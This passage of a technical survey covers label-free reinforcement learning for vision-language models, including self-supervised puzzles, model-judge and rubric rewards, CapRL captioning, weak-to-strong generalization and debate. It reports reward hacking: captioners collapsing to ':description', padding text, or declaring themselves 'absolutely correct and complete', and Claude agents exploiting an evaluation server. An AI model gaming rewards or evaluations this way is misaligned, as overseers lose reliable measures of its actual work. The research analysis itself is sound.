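The solver then trains with GRPO, earning 0.9 for matching the computed answer and 0.1 for the right format.

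This removes the built-in conflict for many questions. The solver can be unsure of a calculation with several steps while the label stays reliable, because the label needs only a few correct readings and a program to do the arithmetic. If five of eight responses make the same reasoning mistake, all five get the lower reward. But when the difficulty lies in reading a single fact, the parse is no more reliable than the solver's answer. Consistent with this, accuracy rose by 7.4 points on questions about differences between chart values and by 5.8 on questions about following diagram arrows, but fell by 0.2 on questions about whether an object is present.

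The parser trains without labels too. It writes four parses of an image, and the checker, which has the same weights, judges every claim in each. The parse with the largest share of confirmed claims becomes a training example if it contains at least four claims and beats the average share by at least 0.10. This produced 4,792 examples from 12,000 images. The trained parser's scores against human annotations rose by 5.0 points on photographs, 6.6 on charts and 7.4 on diagrams, so it wasn't merely learning to get claims past the checker.

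### How accurate are the labels?

Heakl and colleagues had people check the answers to 500 generated questions, split equally among photographs, charts, diagrams and infographics. "Kept" is the share of questions that each method accepted, and "correct" is the share of accepted questions whose answers were right.

| Source of the label | Kept | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five answers | 92.0% | 76.4% |
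| Model judge | 90.8% | 82.2% |
| VQS | 76.0% | 94.4% |

About 24% of the vote labels and 18% of the judge labels were wrong. Voting gave roughly 351 right answers and 109 wrong ones, while VQS gave 359 right and 21 wrong. The comparison slightly favors VQS, because it could discard a quarter of the questions. Voting would also be more accurate if it dropped the quarter it was least certain about, but a loop like VisPlay's deliberately selects those questions.

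The fact check misses some errors. The researchers inserted 247 false claims with a changed number or label, and the checker rejected 244. Natural misreadings are harder to catch because the parser and checker may share them. Of the claims the checker accepted, at least two of four other models rejected 26.7% of those about diagram arrows, 8.3% of those about chart values, and none of those about whether an object exists.

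Checking the recorded facts also can't reveal that one is missing. In one chart of yearly percentages, the parse stopped at 2023 although the values kept rising until 2030, so the program computed the wrong sum for the three highest values. The check caught the error only because the parser had also misread the last three values it recorded.

### Gains, as measured by the inventors

The next table shows the average score of the Qwen3-VL models on ten tests, followed by the gain from each method. VISE, the strongest competing method, rewards a model for giving consistent answers when the image changes in a known way.

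| Model | Before | VQS | VISE | EvoLMM | VisPlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 59.22 | +3.18 | +1.01 | +0.32 | +0.26 |
| 4B | 66.70 | +2.32 | +1.04 | +0.19 | −0.23 |
| 8B | 68.81 | +2.43 | +0.66 | +0.28 | +0.21 |

MMMU and ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, account for about half to two thirds of the VQS gain. At two billion parameters, two more rounds on the same images raised the gain to 3.41 and then 3.84. That is encouraging compared with VisPlay's declining labels, but three rounds are too few to rule out a late collapse like that seen in long runs with voting.

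Better labels seem to be only part of the explanation. With an untrained parser, 86.8% of the computed answers were correct, well above the accuracy of voted answers, yet the two-billion-parameter model's score fell to 58.0, below where it started. Heakl and colleagues attribute the drop to the incorrect answers. But VisPlay's voted labels were probably less accurate, and training on them caused no such drop, so the kind of error or the choice of questions must also matter.

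The VQS team produced all the rival results in the table and had more reason to tune its own method. This is the usual practice in the field, and results can differ a lot depending on who runs the test. The VisPlay paper reports an average gain of 8.2 points for the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on five tests it shares with the paper by Xu and colleagues, who got a gain of 2.4 when they reproduced VisPlay to compare it with RISE. VQS has the best evidence that its labels are correct, but a team without a competing method still needs to confirm its lead in test scores.

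### What "zero data" leaves out

All of these systems start from pretrained models, nearly always instruction-tuned versions that have already been trained on many human questions and answers. People also chose the images and designed much of the training loop.

| System | Images | Some of what people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| VisPlay | 47,000 from a labelled training set | Difficulty range, penalty for repetition |
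| EvoLMM | About 6,000 from six question sets | Target entropy, target length |
| V-Zero | 4,000, mostly geometry | Four-option format, detailed prompts |
| MM-Zero | None | Picture types, rules for complex charts |
| RISE | 47,000, as in VisPlay | Six skills to balance |
| VQS | A collection chosen for VISE | 70 template families, four record formats |

A dataset's choice of images carries information even without the questions. A textbook diagram usually contains everything needed for a good problem, but a random holiday photograph may not. EvoLMM took some of its images from the ChartQA training set, and its largest gain was on the ChartQA test set.

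The dependence on human design is clearest in VQS. Its gain at two billion parameters was 1.9 points with ten template families and 3.18 with all 70. The researchers also let the model write its own questions and programs from the same parses. Only 85.3% of those questions matched what their programs computed, but the model still scored 61.4, compared with 62.4 for the fixed templates. It therefore kept roughly two thirds of the gain without handwritten questions, although people had still designed the records and the checks.

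## Tasks whose answers are known by construction

VQS computes its answers from the model's own reading of an image, so a misreading can still end up in the answer key. Tasks in which a program alters an image and the model must identify the change avoid this problem. For example, if the program rotates a photograph by 90°, the correct answer is 90°. This method needs no human labels and works with almost any photograph.

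Computer-vision researchers have long trained networks on such puzzles, which is called self-supervised learning. *SSL4RL* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) and *SSL-R1* (2026) use the puzzles to compute rewards for reinforcement learning. Generally, a program $c$ converts an image $x$ into an altered image $\tilde x$ and an answer $y$, so that $c(x)=(\tilde x,y)$. The model sees only $\tilde x$ and replies $\hat y$. The reward is $\mathbb{1}[\hat y=y]$, which GRPO uses as before.

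### A jigsaw, step by step

*Visual Jigsaw Post-Training Improves MLLMs* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses 118,000 photographs. A program cuts each one into a three-by-three grid, shuffles the tiles, and shows them to the model as separate images numbered 1 to 9. The model has to list the numbers in the tiles' original order, from top left to bottom right.

Suppose the correct list is 4, 9, 1, 7, 3, 8, 2, 6, 5, and the model swaps the last two numbers. An exact match would score 1. A partly correct list scores 0.2 times the share of correct positions, here $0.2\times 7/9\approx 0.16$. The right layout adds another 0.2. A list that repeats a number scores 0 for accuracy, because otherwise the model could write "4" nine times and always get one position right.

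Partial credit matters because nine tiles have 362,880 possible orders. With an all-or-nothing reward, nearly every group of answers early in training would score all zeros, and Wu and colleagues found that the model then failed to learn the puzzle. Two more correct tiles add only about 0.04 to the partial reward, but GRPO enlarges such small differences, as it did with Zhou and colleagues' length bonus.

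The answer exactly records what the program did, but the model can't always recover it from the picture. Swapping two tiles of clear blue sky makes no visible difference, yet the program still marks one order wrong. These cases should do little harm because the order is random, so the model doesn't learn a consistent mistake from them.

### From the puzzle to other questions

Few people need a model that reassembles photographs, so the training is useful only if the skill carries over. In one early test, it barely carried over to larger puzzles. *Jigsaw-R1* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on photographs cut into two pieces, which raised the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL's score from 50.4%, no better than guessing, to 98.9%. When asked how two strips from a photograph cut into more pieces had been arranged, the trained model scored 65.9% with three strips and 53.9% with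 four, where guessing gives 50%. On a two-by-two grid it scored 14.9%, where guessing gives 12.5%. The model may mostly have learned to match the edges of two halves.

When answering directly, the three-billion-parameter model improved from 69.6% to 73.2% on four ordinary tests of spatial relations, visual details and counting, but the larger model improved only from 80.0% to 80.1%. The larger model gained more when it wrote out its reasoning, from 65.6% to 72.0%, but this was still below the 80.0% it scored before training when answering directly.

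(The same experiments bear on whether VisualThinker-R1-Zero learned to write "But wait!" from its reward. Wang and colleagues found checking and backtracking in the Qwen2-VL base model's puzzle responses before any training, so the habit was probably not new.)

The nine-tile puzzle transferred better, raising the seven-billion-parameter model's score by 1.1 to 6.1 points on all 13 image tests that Wu and colleagues tried. Some of these tests are small. The 3.7-point gain on V\*, which asks about details in large photographs, is seven questions out of 191. Puzzles with four tiles helped much less, which may explain the weak result from two pieces. Supervised training on the correct orders was also less reliable than reinforcement learning. It lowered accuracy at locating described objects from 71.9% to 66.6%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 74.5%.

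Better perception did not reliably improve performance in mathematics. ThinkLite-VL is a version of the model that another team had already trained to reason. After it trained on the same puzzles, its MathVision score rose from 30.9 to 35.2, but its scores on MathVista, MathVerse and MMMU each fell by less than a point.

### Which puzzles helped

Guo and colleagues compared four puzzles on Qwen2.5-VL. The scores are for MMBench, a broad multiple-choice test. In the "harder" column, the puzzles use finer angles, smaller pieces or stronger changes to the image.

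| Puzzle | 3B | 3B, harder | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 73.0 | – | 86.4 |
| By what angle is the image turned? | 80.4 | 79.2 | 87.5 |
| Where does this piece belong? | 80.1 | 81.0 | 86.3 |
| Jigsaw | 77.8 | 75.1 | 87.7 |
| Do these two views show one photograph? | 69.3 | 77.9 | 86.3 |

The last puzzle shows two images after cropping, blurring or recolouring. Training on it with mild changes lowered the smaller model's score by almost four points, but training with strong changes helped. The researchers think the mild version was too easy and taught superficial cues. Their harder jigsaw helped less than the easy one, the reverse of what Wu and colleagues found. One possible reason is that the jigsaw's reward, as published, gives no partial credit.

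The large gains at three billion parameters are less impressive than they look. After rotation training, accuracy on questions about how people in a photograph are related rose from 38.4% to 88.4%, although knowing which way up a photograph goes should hardly help with such questions. Even the mild version of the last puzzle raised this score to 81.4% while lowering the overall average, so the training probably changed how the model answers these questions. The puzzle images also came from MMBench itself, though without its questions. At seven billion parameters, the best puzzle added 1.4 points.

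*Spatial-SSRL* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined five puzzles, two of which need a measured distance from the camera to each point in the image. On the hardest puzzles, fewer than 5% of the untrained model's responses had a valid format, so the researchers began with a cold start of about 3,600 examples. The average over seven spatial tests rose by 4.6 points for the three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL and 3.9 for the seven-billion-parameter version, but only 1.3 for the newer Qwen3-VL-4B.

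Individual puzzles had uneven effects. Training the seven-billion-parameter model only to sort regions by distance raised its accuracy on questions about objects' height from 52.6% to 63.5%, but lowered its maze accuracy from 35.1% to 28.7%. Training it to spot a flipped tile instead raised maze accuracy to 43.6%.

Wu and colleagues also tried sorting points by distance, which raised accuracy on a test of depth from 54.5% to 71.6%, but by only 0.7 points on a broader test of three-dimensional reasoning. They say two other puzzles, which involved matching photographs to camera movements or to positions on a map, brought no significant improvement. That seems slightly harsh, because both puzzles raised most of the eight scores, though they lowered the score on the broader test.

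### Easier to pose than to solve

All these puzzles are easier to make and check than to solve. A program can shuffle tiles without understanding the picture, but putting them back may require recognizing what they show. To check the result, the program only has to compare two lists. Checking was also easier than solving in the Countdown experiment, but there the model did the checking.

*ViCrit* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same asymmetry to image descriptions. GPT-4 changes one detail, such as an object or a colour, in human-written captions that average 196 words. The model is trained to find the changed words, rather than to write a description that must be graded. Because any detail could be the wrong one, the model must compare the whole caption with the image, but a program can check its answer by matching a few words.

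This method still needs human captions as labels. The model also earns no reward for reporting a mistake the human writer made. The published rule lets the model copy extra words around the error, so taken literally, it would reward copying the entire caption.

The model evidently learned more than that. On a separate set of planted errors, where answers had to match exactly, the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL improved from 21.9% to 35.6%. Its average score on eight general tests rose from 50.6 to 53.0, and the 72-billion-parameter model's rose from 59.8 to 63.2, with gains in mathematics as well as perception. But the smaller model's accuracy at noticing misquoted text fell from 45.6% to 21.5%, which the researchers blame on an imbalance in their training data.

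### Consistency is weaker than a known answer

Some methods know how the image changed but not what the right answer was to begin with. VISE, from Venkatraman, Thawkar and colleagues (2026), in *Paying More Attention to Visual Tokens in Self-Evolving Large Multimodal Models*, has the model name an object in an unlabelled image and draw a box around it. A program then mirrors, crops or slightly rotates the image, and the model draws a second box. The program also moves the first box by the same transformation, and rewards the model if the two agree:

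$$R_{\text{geo}}=\frac{\text{GIoU}(B_{\text{moved}},B_{\text{new}})+1}{2}.$$

GIoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, minus a penalty for empty space around them. It is 1 for identical boxes and approaches −1 for small boxes far apart.

Suppose an image is 1,000 units wide and the model, looking for a dog, draws a box from 100 to 300. In the mirror image, the box should run from 700 to 900. If the model boxes a cat in both images, the boxes still agree and the reward is 1. The program has a rule for mirroring boxes but no record of where the dog is, so it can check only whether the second answer follows from the first.

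A model can't earn the full reward on a jigsaw by repeating the same mistake, because the program that shuffled the tiles has the correct order. If 10 of 16 responses swap the same two tiles and the other 6 are right, GRPO reinforces the 6, whereas it would reinforce the 10 if the reward came from a majority vote.

Consistency is not enough, so Venkatraman and colleagues add a second check. The program blurs the inside of the first box, and the model earns a further reward only if it reports that the object was visible before and isn't now. Boxing the cat then fails, because the dog is still visible. But a model that mistakes the cat for a dog passes both checks. A model that draws its box around the whole image also passes, at least when the program mirrors the image, because the box stays the same and blurring everything hides the dog. The penalty for drifting from the starting model may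 keep the model from learning this shortcut.

VISE improved image descriptions. With the two-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, CIDEr, which compares a caption's wording with captions that people wrote, rose from 21.5 to 38.4 on a set of everyday photographs. Some of that gain could reflect a change of style, but the share of mentioned objects that weren't in the image also fell by 5.0 points, which is better evidence of improvement. In the VQS paper's comparison, however, VISE raised scores on general tests by only about a point.

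### A game with a known spy

*Vision-Zero* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has five copies of one model play a version of the party game "Who Is the Spy?". Four civilians see the same image, while the spy sees a blank one. The players take turns giving clues about the image, and the spy has to invent plausible ones from what the others have said. After two rounds the civilians vote on who the spy is, and the correct answer is already known because the program assigned the images.

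A correct vote earns 1, a wrong vote −1 and an abstention −0.5, and GRPO compares the four civilians' rewards. The reward for each clue depends on the votes that follow. Suppose three civilians vote for the spy and one accuses civilian A. The spy gets −0.275, A gets about −0.006, and the other three get about +0.094 each, which adds up to zero. Training switches from votes to clues once the civilians identify the spy about 90% of the time, and switches back when they fail too often.

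Only the votes have a known correct answer. The reward for a clue depends on whether other copies of the model find it suspicious, so a false clue can go undetected if they all misread a label in the same way. On LogicVista, training on the votes alone scored within about a point of the full method, while training on the clues alone scored about two points below it.

Training on 2,000 computer-drawn scenes raised the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL's average over six mathematics and logic tests from 41.1 to 44.3. Charts and photographs worked about equally well. MM-Eureka, which was trained on mathematics problems with correct answers, averaged about 42.3 on the same tests.

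This result is striking for a game without any mathematics, but blind training also raises such scores. Perception tests are better evidence of how well the model reads images, and the gains there are small. The MMVP score rose from 76.8 to 79.5, which is about eight more correct answers. Giving the civilians a written description instead of an image would help show how much the pictures contribute.

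### What a program cannot construct

A program can rotate the triangle diagram or cut it into tiles and record exactly what it did. That record doesn't show that the marks on AB and BC mean equal sides, or that the answer is 25.9. Ye and colleagues' coordinate scenes came closer to ordinary questions only because a program had drawn everything in them.

*EVE* (2026) makes the puzzles more varied by having the model write code that edits an image. A solver must match the edited images to the settings that produced them, and running the code determines the correct answer. This method can produce a practically unlimited number of puzzles, but all of them are about image edits.

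A model can also solve a puzzle by a shortcut, even when the answer key is perfect. Liu and colleagues sometimes blank out a tile so that the model can't solve a jigsaw just by matching edges, and Wu and colleagues trim the ends of video clips for a similar reason. Researchers can't tell from the puzzle score whether these precautions worked. They have to test the model on ordinary questions with known answers, so they still need labels to choose a puzzle, though not to train on it.

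## Tasks with no single correct answer

Researchers can't turn most questions about pictures into puzzles like these. Those questions lack reference answers for different reasons, and the reason determines what could replace the answer.

Majority voting and self-written questions mostly suit tasks that have a correct answer nobody has written down, such as counting the bicycles in a photograph. Researchers can find out how well these methods work by counting the bicycles in a few hundred photographs themselves.

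A faint shadow on a chest X-ray either is or isn't a tumour, but experienced radiologists can disagree about which, and neither side can prove its case from the image alone. If we ask more radiologists, the majority may still be wrong.

A photograph of a street market has no single correct description. One good description may begin with the fruit stalls and another with the crowd. But a description can still be wrong, for example if it mentions a fountain that isn't there.

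### Ratings from a model judge

Older automatic rewards for descriptions count the words shared with a reference description, which penalizes good descriptions that use different words. Many researchers instead have another model, the judge, rate each description, say from 1 to 10, and use the rating as the reward in GRPO. Instead of relying on a label, this method assumes that better descriptions get higher ratings. The assumption has to hold even for very odd descriptions, because training pushes the model toward anything the judge overrates.

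In *CapRL*, Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained the three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL to caption images, using scores from one of two judge models as the reward. The first judge had learned from short captions and scored short ones higher, so the captions shrank until the model wrote only ":description". The second scored long captions higher, and the model learned to add long passages unrelated to the image. The researchers then had a text-only model answer questions from 11 tests using only the captions. It averaged 39.9 with captions from before this training, 38.4 after training with the first judge and 42.5 after training with the second. They call such rewards "fundamentally unreliable", which fits the first judge better than the second, since training with the second raised the average.

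Giving the judge a reference description doesn't reliably prevent this. When Huang, Salekin and colleagues (2026) tried it in *RubiCap* with a model of the same size, the model learned to call its description "absolutely correct and complete" without describing anything. GPT-4.1 preferred its captions to the untrained model's in only 7.8% of comparisons.

### Written criteria

A rubric replaces the overall rating with a checklist written for one particular question. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, applied this to text-only questions in medicine and science. A strong model writes 7 to 20 criteria, each with a weight $w_j$, and a judge decides whether the response meets each one ($c_j$ is 1 or 0). The reward is

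$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

With a single criterion that compares the answer with a key, this is the ordinary outcome reward.

One of the questions used by Gunjal and colleagues is how much sodium bicarbonate a patient should receive in the first four hours. Its rubric has two essential criteria weighted 1 each, three important ones at 0.7 each, an optional one at 0.3 and one about avoiding a common mistake at 0.9, for a total of 5.3. Recommending a safe dose is one of the essential criteria. A response that meets every other criterion still scores $4.3/5.3\approx 0.81$, even though the question was about the dose. Gunjal and colleagues got better results overall by showing the judge the whole list and asking for a single rating, which at least lets the judge treat such a failure as decisive.

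They used this second version to train a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 3,500 questions from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. The scores are for 1,000 other HealthBench conversations.

| Source of the reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
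| Rubric written with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

Criteria raised the score from 23.9% to 32.0% when there was no reference answer, but the best result still depended on having one. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, so some of the gain may be specific to that judge.

Rubrics work only if the criteria cover what makes a response good and the judge applies them correctly. Gunjal and colleagues tested judges on pairs of responses, one approved by a practitioner and the other deliberately altered by the researchers. When given criteria, judges of every size more often gave the approved response the higher score, and small judges improved the most. Rubrics can also help where an answer key exists. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining rubric rewards with answer-key rewards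 did better than using either alone.

Huang and colleagues adapted rubrics to images without using descriptions written by people as references. Five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, describe each image. Gemini then treats a detail as accurate if at least three of the five mention it, and compares these details with a description by the model in training. Each omission or mistake becomes a yes-or-no criterion with a weight of 1, 2 or 3. For a picture of a cake, one criterion was whether the description identified the inscription "24 CARROT CAKE". A text-only model checks new descriptions against these criteria.

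This is majority voting among different models, so it assumes that they rarely misread an image in the same way. The text-only judge can't correct a false criterion because it doesn't receive the image. A response also isn't penalized for a false detail that no criterion covers.

After training on 50,000 images, the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL wrote captions that GPT-4.1 rated above the original model's in 70.8% of comparisons. Human experts also ranked the trained model above the competing methods, which is better evidence because it doesn't depend on another model's ratings.

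### Scoring a caption by its usefulness

CapRL doesn't ask whether a caption is good, only whether someone could use it in place of the image. A multimodal model writes a caption $c$, and a text-only model $M$ answers multiple-choice questions about the image from the caption alone. With $a_k$ for the correct answer to question $q_k$, the reward over $N$ sampled questions is

$$R(c)=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[M(c,q_k)=a_k].$$

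If the caption mentions a red frisbee, $M$ can answer a question about the frisbee's colour. A caption that lets $M$ answer three of four questions gets a reward of 0.75. Vision-SR1 used a similar second reward for descriptions, but its question was the original problem and its answer came from an existing answer key.

In CapRL, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL writes both the questions and the answers. Xing and colleagues keep a question only if the 3-billion-parameter version answers it correctly with the image and wrongly without it. They also train this smaller model, so it could already answer every training question from the image, and the reward mostly teaches it to write down information it can already extract from images.

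The trained model's captions raised the average score on the 11 tests from 39.9 to 48.3, the same as with captions from the untrained 72-billion-parameter model. The score on InfoVQA, which asks about infographics, rose from 40.2 to 64.8, but the MathVision score barely changed.

This test closely resembles the reward, because in both a small Qwen model answers questions from a caption. In a second, more independent experiment, Xing and colleagues wrote new captions for an existing collection of about a million images and used them to train another multimodal model. That model averaged 59.9 on 12 tests, compared with 57.1 with the original captions. *CapRL++* (2026) extends the method to video.

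This assumes that the questions cover what a reader needs and that the larger model's answers are right. As with rubrics, a false statement goes unpenalized if nothing tests for it. *CCCaption* (2026) lists wordiness and severe hallucination among the problems that reinforcement learning has brought to captioning, and rewards correctness as well as completeness. *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits each caption into claims and checks them against the video, though its reference captions still come from Gemini. Huang and colleagues also found that CapRL's model often adds a statement that its caption contains "sufficient information to answer any related questions".

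Researchers could directly check rubrics and CapRL using scenes drawn by a program, since the program has a complete list of what each picture contains. They could insert one false detail into an accurate caption and count how often the reward falls.

### A scorer trained without human preferences

Judges usually learn from pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one. *MSRL* (2026) reports that such data are scarce for images, so it trains judges partly on text-only preferences. This raised accuracy on VL-RewardBench, a test of judging responses about images, from 66.6% to 75.9%.

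Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, use no human preferences for training. A program takes an existing caption and usually changes a fact in it, for example by turning a red fence blue. The scorer has to rank the original higher. A frozen Qwen3-VL model processes the image and caption, and the scorer averages the vectors from one of its middle layers over the caption's tokens. If $h$ is that average, the score is $s=w^\top h$. Only the weights $w$ change, and the smallest version has just 2,048 of them. For an original with score $s^+$ and an edited copy with score $s^-$, training reduces

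$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(s^+-s^-)}},$$

where $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as the original's lead grows.

The method assumes that the original is more accurate than the edited copy, but this doesn't have to be true every time. In a simplified model, a share $\eta$ of the originals is correct, and every edit turns a correct caption into a wrong one or the reverse. The best scorer then puts the correct version ahead by $\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$. With 90% correct originals the lead is about 2.2, and it stays positive as long as more than half are correct. (People wrote the captions, and the researchers used labelled comparisons to choose the layer, so the method isn't free of human work.)

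The scorer's performance depends heavily on the kind of wrong caption used in training. When Li and colleagues paired human captions with a model's captions for the same images, the scorer learned to recognize human writing and did worse than chance on a test of its judgment. With edited captions, the 32-billion-parameter version agreed with the human preferences in VL-RewardBench 72.4% of the time, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o.

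The researchers then tested whether a better benchmark result makes a scorer more useful. They had Qwen3-VL models write 16 responses to each of 500 hard questions about photographs, and each method selected one. The table shows the percentage of selected responses that were correct.

| Selection method | 2B model's responses | 8B model's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 73.6 | 66.8 |
| Scorer built on the 2B model | 74.2 | 77.6 |
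| Scorer built on the 8B model | 76.2 | 74.0 |
| Highest probability under the untrained 2B model | 71.4 | 76.0 |

The scorer built on the larger model did better on the benchmark but was 3.6 points worse at choosing among the larger model's responses. Across all their selection tests, Li and colleagues found that a higher benchmark rank predicted neither better nor worse selection. On these questions, the larger model was often confidently wrong, and both scorers clearly beat a majority vote. But picking the most probable response worked about as well as using the scorers and needed no training.

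The captions the scorers chose were no better than the model's default caption. The scorers ranked a real caption above a copy with one error planted by a program at least 93% of the time, but they couldn't identify the most accurate of 16 real captions. A model's own mistakes are evidently not much like the planted ones.

Training the scorer on the model's own right and wrong responses helped with captions but lowered accuracy on VL-RewardBench from 67.9% to 61.5%. The share of chosen captions that mentioned an absent object was 5.1 points lower than the share for default captions. However, known object lists and answer keys determined which responses were right, so the improvement depended on having correct answers.

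It is also unclear whether the scorer helps train a model. Li and colleagues trained the two-billion-parameter model on pairs of its own responses, making the preferred response in each pair more likely. With the scorer's preferences, the share of captions mentioning absent objects fell from 44.6% to 39.0%. With random preferences, it fell to 41.2%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the scorer.

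### Learning from a weaker supervisor

A better judge of captions doesn't help much with the X-ray if nobody can tell which reading is right. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by using a weak model in place of the fallible expert. They trained the weak model on true labels, had it label new examples, and trained a stronger model on those labels. The strong model could learn to copy the weak model's mistakes. But if it already has the relevant ability from pretraining, imperfect labels may be enough to bring that ability out.

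They measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{strong model on weak labels}-\text{weak model}}{\text{strong model on true labels}-\text{weak model}}.$$

A value of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means the weak labels worked as well as true ones.

In the vision experiment, the teacher was AlexNet, an early image classifier that gets 56.6% of ImageNet photographs right. It labelled 40,000 photographs. The students were two networks pretrained on images without labels, and Burns and colleagues trained only a final linear layer on top of each.

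| Student | AlexNet's labels | True labels | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| ViT-B/8 | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

Both students beat their teacher. The stronger one was more accurate but recovered a smaller share of its gap, because that gap was larger. On language tasks, GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level teacher recovered about half the gap, and nearly 80% with an added term that encouraged confident predictions. The image result is cleaner in one respect, because the image networks were pretrained without labels, while GPT-4's pretraining data already included a great deal of human-quality work.

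The method assumes that the student already has the ability and won't learn to predict the teacher's errors. Burns and colleagues tested the second assumption by writing the weak label into every prompt, so that the student could easily copy it. The share recovered fell from about 0.2 to almost zero. Random errors did far less harm, as with the wrong answer keys described earlier. If radiologists regularly mistake one kind of overlapping rib for a tumour, a capable model trained on their labels can learn the same mistake.

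Later work supports the first part of the assumption. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that a simplified network can learn from a weak teacher without losing a hard skill acquired in pretraining, but notes that too much training on the teacher's labels can erase the skill. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* similarly finds that the success of reinforcement learning with noisy or self-generated rewards depended largely on the model before this training. When reinforcement learning failed, supervised training on explicit reasoning helped.

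Weak-to-strong training has also made some progress with images. *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification* (Li, Erfani and Feng, 2025) reports a 3.67% improvement over strong baselines with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. *Generalizable Video Quality Assessment via Weak-to-Strong Learning* (2025) uses several different weak teachers, so their errors should coincide less often.

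The most dramatic result is from a text experiment with two small Qwen models, described in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026). Human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in seven days, and Claude agents raised this to 97% in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. But the agents could submit their attempts to an evaluation server, so true labels guided the search. Anthropic also reports that the agents exploited the evaluation in ways it hadn't anticipated, and according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gains vanished in production. A method tuned on tasks with known answers may not work on the tasks it is needed for, where the answers are unknown.

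For X-rays, a fair check would use patients whose biopsies later established the diagnosis. Researchers could train a model on radiologists' opinions alone and see whether its diagnoses match the biopsy results more often than the radiologists' do.

### Debate

Debate is meant to make the supervisor's job easier. Two models defend different answers to the same question and attack each other's arguments. A judge who couldn't have answered the question alone picks the winner, and training rewards that model. This assumes that a false answer is harder to defend than a true one against an equally capable opponent.

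Suppose one model argues that the answer to the triangle problem is 25.9 and the other argues for 28.8. If both reason correctly, the debate soon narrows to whether a label reads 54° or 64°. The judge then only has to read that label, without doing any trigonometry. But debate can't help a judge who misreads the label, and an X-ray has no printed label to check.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) and tested it on images of handwritten digits. Two programs with access to the whole digit took turns revealing pixels, one to support the right label and the other to support a wrong one. The judge, a classifier, received only those pixels. Its accuracy was 88.9% with six pixels, compared with 59.4% for six chosen at random. With four pixels it was 85.2%, compared with 48.2% for four chosen at random.

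The rules made honesty easier than in a real argument, because a debater could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't invent any. A model arguing in words can claim that a shadow has a sharp edge when it doesn't. A harder test would use visual questions with reference answers, let the debaters claim anything, and show the judge only a small part of the image. If stronger debaters made the judge choose the wrong answer more often, the assumption would be false for that kind of question.
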